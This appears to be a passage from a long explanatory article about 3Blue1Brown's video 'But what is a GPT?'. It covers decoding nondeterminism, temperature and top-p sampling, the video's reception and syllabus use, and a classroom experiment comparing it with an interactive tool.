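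Greedy decoding can produce different text from the same prompt, even though it always picks the most likely next token. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

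The differences begin with rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. He showed that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result each time, so the differences here aren't explained by the chip's parallel cores, which many engineers had blamed because they can finish in an unpredictable order.

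The cause is the number of requests the server handles together. The software adds numbers in a different order for a small batch than for a large one, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change your logits. This usually has no visible effect, but when two logits are almost tied, it can change which is larger, and the loop then continues with different text.

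He rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed a test with a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the fix as an option, with the average slowdown reduced to about 34 percent. Users can also keep the same seed, the starting number for the random draws, to make answers repeatable even above temperature zero.

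Rounding also affects reinforcement learning, where one program often generates the model's answers and another computes the weight updates. Rounding differences can lead the two programs to assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch, but training ran smoothly when both programs computed identical numbers.

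### Is temperature a creativity setting?

In the formula, a higher temperature makes unusual choices more frequent but gives no information about which of them are good. That is a reason to doubt that temperature controls creativity. The two stories may suggest that it does, but two samples are too few to settle the question.

The same temperature also applies to every token. After "there was a", hundreds of continuations could begin a decent story, and a higher temperature makes the program more likely to pick the less obvious ones. But after "cle" and "ve", in a sentence about the cleverest thinker of all time, only "rest" is correct, and a higher temperature makes a misspelling more likely. This may be why Sanderson's second story started well. Many continuations would have worked in the opening, but the sentences that followed also needed correct grammar and a consistent plot.

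Top-p sampling deals with part of this problem. The program ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If "Snape" has a probability of 0.67, "Lupin" 0.24 and "owl" 0.09, then with p = 0.9 the program discards "owl" and rescales "Snape" to 0.73 and "Lupin" to 0.27.

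Top-k sampling, by contrast, keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as the 20 Sanderson used. Top-p keeps many tokens when many are plausible and only one when that token has a probability of 0.98. Neither method improves the model's ranking. If the logits favour a Goldilocks story, a more original plot requires a different prompt, a different model or the chance selection of less likely tokens.

### Who can still change it

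Temperature is still a standard setting for anyone who runs a model with public weights, and the interactive tool Transformer Explainer has a slider for it. Anthropic has gradually stopped letting users set it on its own models. In 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it began rejecting requests that set both temperature and top-p, though users could still set either one alone. Its newer Opus models, starting with Claude Opus 4.7, return an error for any temperature other than the default, according to its release notes for Opus 4.8.

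The restriction now covers the company's strongest public model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. Users can instead choose among five levels of "effort", which control how deeply the model reasons before it answers. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists all three settings as unsupported for Claude Sonnet 5.

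The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still lets users change the temperature, top-p and top-k. Anthropic now watermarks that model's text, but according to its *Release notes* (2026), the watermark may be missing if the user has changed any of these settings.

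## How the video was received, and what people learn from it

By August 2026, "But what is a GPT?" had about 11 million views and 233,000 likes. It ranks first in Awesome Papers' *Top videos*, a ranking of talks and explainers about language models that uses counts from YouTube's data service. *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a three-and-a-half-hour introduction by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, is second with 8.4 million views. Karpathy's *Let's build GPT*, in which he programs a small model from scratch, has 7.6 million. The ranking is also based on how strongly viewers responded and whether the site trusts the channel, but Sanderson's video has more views and likes than either of Karpathy's.

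Comparing view counts between chapters gives a rough idea of how far people got in the series, though the counts don't measure whether anyone finished a video, rewatched it or understood it. The next chapter covers attention, which Sanderson calls the heart of the transformer, and has 4.4 million views, 40 percent as many as this one. If nobody watched either video twice, at least 60 percent of the people who saw this one never saw the next. Some of them may have learned about attention elsewhere.

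### Early reactions

Bill Benzon posted the video on his blog, New Savanna, the day after it came out. In *But what is a GPT?* (2024), he counted 488 days since the release of ChatGPT and wrote that such a video would ideally have appeared no later than ChatGPT itself, for people who were curious but couldn't follow the technical papers. He didn't blame Sanderson or OpenAI for the delay, which he took as a measure of how much trouble society has adjusting to the technology. He thought an earlier video might have reduced the confusion, but wouldn't have stopped people from calling the models "stochastic parrots" (systems that string words together without understanding them), which he considers an ideological judgment.

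GPT-3 dates from 2020, so Sanderson could have made almost the same video in 2021, but far fewer people would have had a reason to watch it.

The next chapter explains attention. Four days after its release, the programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *3Blue1Brown*, called it "by far the clearest explanation I've seen of the topic anywhere". His praise therefore doesn't cover Sanderson's explanations of embeddings or softmax. Willison also wondered how Sanderson made the pictures, and found that he had written his own open-source animation library, manim.

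### On the syllabus

Several courses use the video as preparation. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is the curriculum of an eight-week reading group run by MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group. It begins with an optional self-study week on machine learning, which most participants can skip. The main resource in MAIA's *Week 0* is chapters 1 to 6 of Sanderson's series, about two hours of video. MAIA calls a solid understanding of these chapters "fully sufficient" for the week's two goals, which are to explain at a high level how training works and to describe the basic architecture of a transformer.

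Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* (2024) also recommends the series, except for chapter 7, which covers multilayer perceptrons. AI Safety UCI, a student group in Irvine, California, makes the same recommendation in identical wording, with the same readings around it. Probably one group copied the list from the other or both copied it from a third, so the two recommendations are weaker evidence of the video's standing than independent ones would be.

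A resource list from Illinois Wesleyan University lists this chapter separately. It says the video will probably repeat things students have seen before, but advises them to make sure they have the right foundation for the next two. projectshft's *Transformers (GPT)*, a lesson from an AI training course, retells the video in writing.

Courses for less technical audiences tend to choose other material by Sanderson. Harvard's AI safety student team, AISST (2025), assigned its policy fellows the first 12.5 minutes of his 2017 chapter on what a neural network is, and BASIS, another student group, kept the assignment when it adapted Harvard's curriculum. That chapter is about recognizing handwritten digits, so it doesn't explain how a network produces text. *Unit 1*, from the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, lists Sanderson's eight-minute introduction to language models. A computer science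 course at Calvin University recommends the same short video, and Durham University's *Generative AI* links to its written version.

### An experiment with 90 beginners

In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what beginners could answer after using three kinds of material: an interactive tool the researchers had built, Jay Alammar's illustrated blog post on GPT-2, and a 3Blue1Brown video. The tool runs GPT-2 in the user's browser, where people can type their own text, follow it through the model and see how the temperature slider changes the probabilities. A 20-step guide leads them through it.

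The researchers recruited people on Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies. They accepted only people who wanted to learn how text-generating AI works and who said they didn't yet understand it. They randomly assigned each person one kind of material. Participants could study it for up to 45 minutes, then answered seven multiple-choice questions from memory and rated their understanding of each topic on a five-point scale. The final sample was 90 people, 30 for each kind of material.

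The tool group got 73.3 percent of the answers right, or about five out of seven. The video and blog groups both did significantly worse, with scores close to each other. In the table, p is the probability of an advantage at least this large arising by chance if the tool were no better.

| | Tool compared with blog | Tool compared with video |
|---|---|---|
| Whole quiz | better (p = 0.021) | better (p = 0.021) |
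| Question on overall architecture | no significant difference | better (p = 0.026) |
| Questions on attention | marginally better (p = 0.056) | marginally better (p = 0.056) |
| Question on temperature and sampling | better (p = 0.011) | no significant difference |
| Self-rated understanding | higher (p = 0.006) | about the same |
| Rating of the learning experience | higher (p = 0.026) | higher (p = 0.033) |

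The video group rated its understanding about as highly as the tool group did, but scored lower. Cho and colleagues suggest that this may be "illusory understanding", in which a coherent story can leave people feeling they understand something without helping them recall it. One viewer who rated their understanding at 4 out of 5 wrote, "When I got to the quiz, I didn't really remember the details." Another found the video hard to remember but not confusing. Several suggested adding quizzes or activities along the way.

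These comments also fit a simpler explanation: people may have followed the video well and then forgotten parts of it. If so, their high ratings for understanding were accurate, and the closed-book quiz measured memory. The ratings also don't show that videos in particular make people overconfident. Testing that would mean comparing the video group's ratings with the blog group's, since the two groups scored about the same, but the planned tests compared only the tool with each of the others.

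### Was it this video?

The paper describes the material as 3Blue1Brown's "Transformers video series". A footnote there links to "But what is a GPT?", and the first bibliography entry gives the same address with the video's original title. So the video was almost certainly part of what participants watched.

Viewers in the study may have seen more than this video. Two of the seven quiz questions are about what queries, keys and values do in attention and why a model uses several attention heads, and a third is about why a multilayer perceptron comes after attention. Sanderson leaves the details of all three to later chapters, yet Cho and colleagues say that the quiz covered only concepts found in all three materials. They also removed passages they considered irrelevant, such as those on image generation, and the edited material took about 30 minutes to study. Viewers most likely saw an edited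 selection from several chapters. If they saw only this one, three of the questions were about things it barely explains, and the comparison was unfair to it.

Either way, the result doesn't measure the video as Sanderson published it. The question on temperature and sampling is the most relevant, because this chapter covers temperature in full and the tool has sliders for it. The tool group did not do significantly better than the video group on that question, but with only one question and 30 people in each group, only a large difference would have been statistically significant.

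The design favoured the tool in some ways. Two of the three instructors who helped choose the learning objectives and reviewed the quiz also co-wrote the paper. The statistical tests were one-sided, so they could detect only differences in the tool's favour. If the p-values are doubled to roughly approximate two-sided tests, the advantage on the whole quiz remains significant at about 0.04, but the advantage in learning experience doesn't. The researchers also excluded 38 of the original 128 participants for signs of inattention, such as answering too quickly or spending less than about five minutes with the material. They did this after people had received their material, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

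The experiment can't show how much the video group learned, mainly because nobody took the quiz beforehand. No group took it without studying, either. A viewer who got four questions right might have already known two of the answers, or guessed them. The experiment is reasonable evidence that this tool helped beginners more than the other materials did in the first hour, but it can't show what anyone remembered a month later.

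### Is the lack of interactivity a problem?

Kasner and Dušek (2026) make a related criticism in *AnimatedLLM*, classing Sanderson's video with static materials that are useful for self-study but "lack interactivity". Their alternative, a web application for people without a technical background, animates how a model generates text and how it learns from text in pretraining. Users can switch between models, including GPT-2 and Qwen 3, and choose from five languages.

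The criticism is correct, since a viewer who wonders what would happen to "Snape" at a temperature of 3 can't find out from the video. But AnimatedLLM doesn't offer much more freedom, because it replays results its developers computed in advance for a fixed set of prompts. Users choose an example, then play, pause or step through the animation. To try their own sentence, they need Transformer Explainer or the Python scripts that come with AnimatedLLM. Kasner and Dušek tried early versions at events for high school students and report generally positive feedback, which isn't a test of learning.

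Sanderson's website makes up for some of this, since the written versions of his lessons often contain more interactive elements than the videos, according to 3Blue1Brown's *About the Channel*. Teachers can also combine the two formats. Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* recommends always starting with a 3Blue1Brown video if there is one on the topic, and later has students examine attention in class with a tool such as Transformer Explainer. The experiment only compared the formats with each other, so it did not test whether a video followed by a tool works better than either alone.

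### Does architecture explain behaviour?

In December 2025, a commenter on Hacker News raised a different objection, that studying the architecture doesn't explain how large models behave. This is largely true. A GPT has the same architecture before and after training, but before training it writes gibberish. The difference is entirely in the weights, and nobody could tell from a diagram of attention blocks that Claude plans some of its rhymes in advance.

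In *Large Language Models explained briefly*, the written version of the short introduction, Sanderson and Sun (2024) say that researchers design the framework, but the specific behaviour emerges as training tunes hundreds of billions of parameters. They add that this makes it "incredibly challenging" to understand why a model makes the exact predictions it does.

Still, the architecture directly explains some behaviour, such as why models lose track of the start of a long conversation. Another example, which Loyola Marymount University gives its students, is that language models were long bad at counting the letters in "strawberry" because they work with tokens. People also need to know the architecture to study behaviour it doesn't explain directly. They can't follow the experiments on rhyme, for instance, without knowing that each token has its own vector and that later tokens can draw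 on it.

### Shorter, longer and more general

Sanderson published two more versions of the explanation on 20 November 2024. The shorter one, *Large Language Models explained briefly*, lasts eight minutes and has 7.1 million views. He made it for an exhibit at the Computer History Museum in California, according to the YouTube description, which Saka reproduces in *A video*.

It begins with a torn film script that is missing an AI assistant's reply, and a machine that predicts the next word fills it in. To convey the scale of training, Sanderson says that a person would need more than 2,600 years to read the text used for GPT-3 without a break. At a billion additions and multiplications per second, he adds, the computation for the largest models would take well over 100 million years. That works out to more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

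The short version describes a model that sees all but the last word of an example and predicts that word. "But what is a GPT?" is more precise, explaining that the model learns from a prediction at every position. The short version is better on post-training, which the longer video mentions only as an "added step". It describes workers who flag unhelpful or problematic answers, and calls this stage just as important as pretraining. For someone who mainly wants to know why ChatGPT behaves like an assistant, the eight-minute version is the better place to start.

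The other version is *Visualizing transformers and attention* (Sanderson, 2024), a talk he gave to technology professionals at an event held by the software company TNG. It covers the subjects of both this chapter and the next, which is on attention, so it suits viewers who would otherwise stop after this one.

In 2026, Sanderson returned to the same ideas in a series on compression and intelligence. Prediction and compression are closely connected, because a good compressor gives short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. If a model gives a token probability p, the ideal code for it is −log₂ p bits long. In the earlier example, "Snape", at probability 0.665, takes about 0.6 bits, and "owl", at 0.09, takes about 3.5. These are the training losses of 0.41 and 2.41 in different units, so as a model gets better at predicting a text, the text can be stored in fewer bits.
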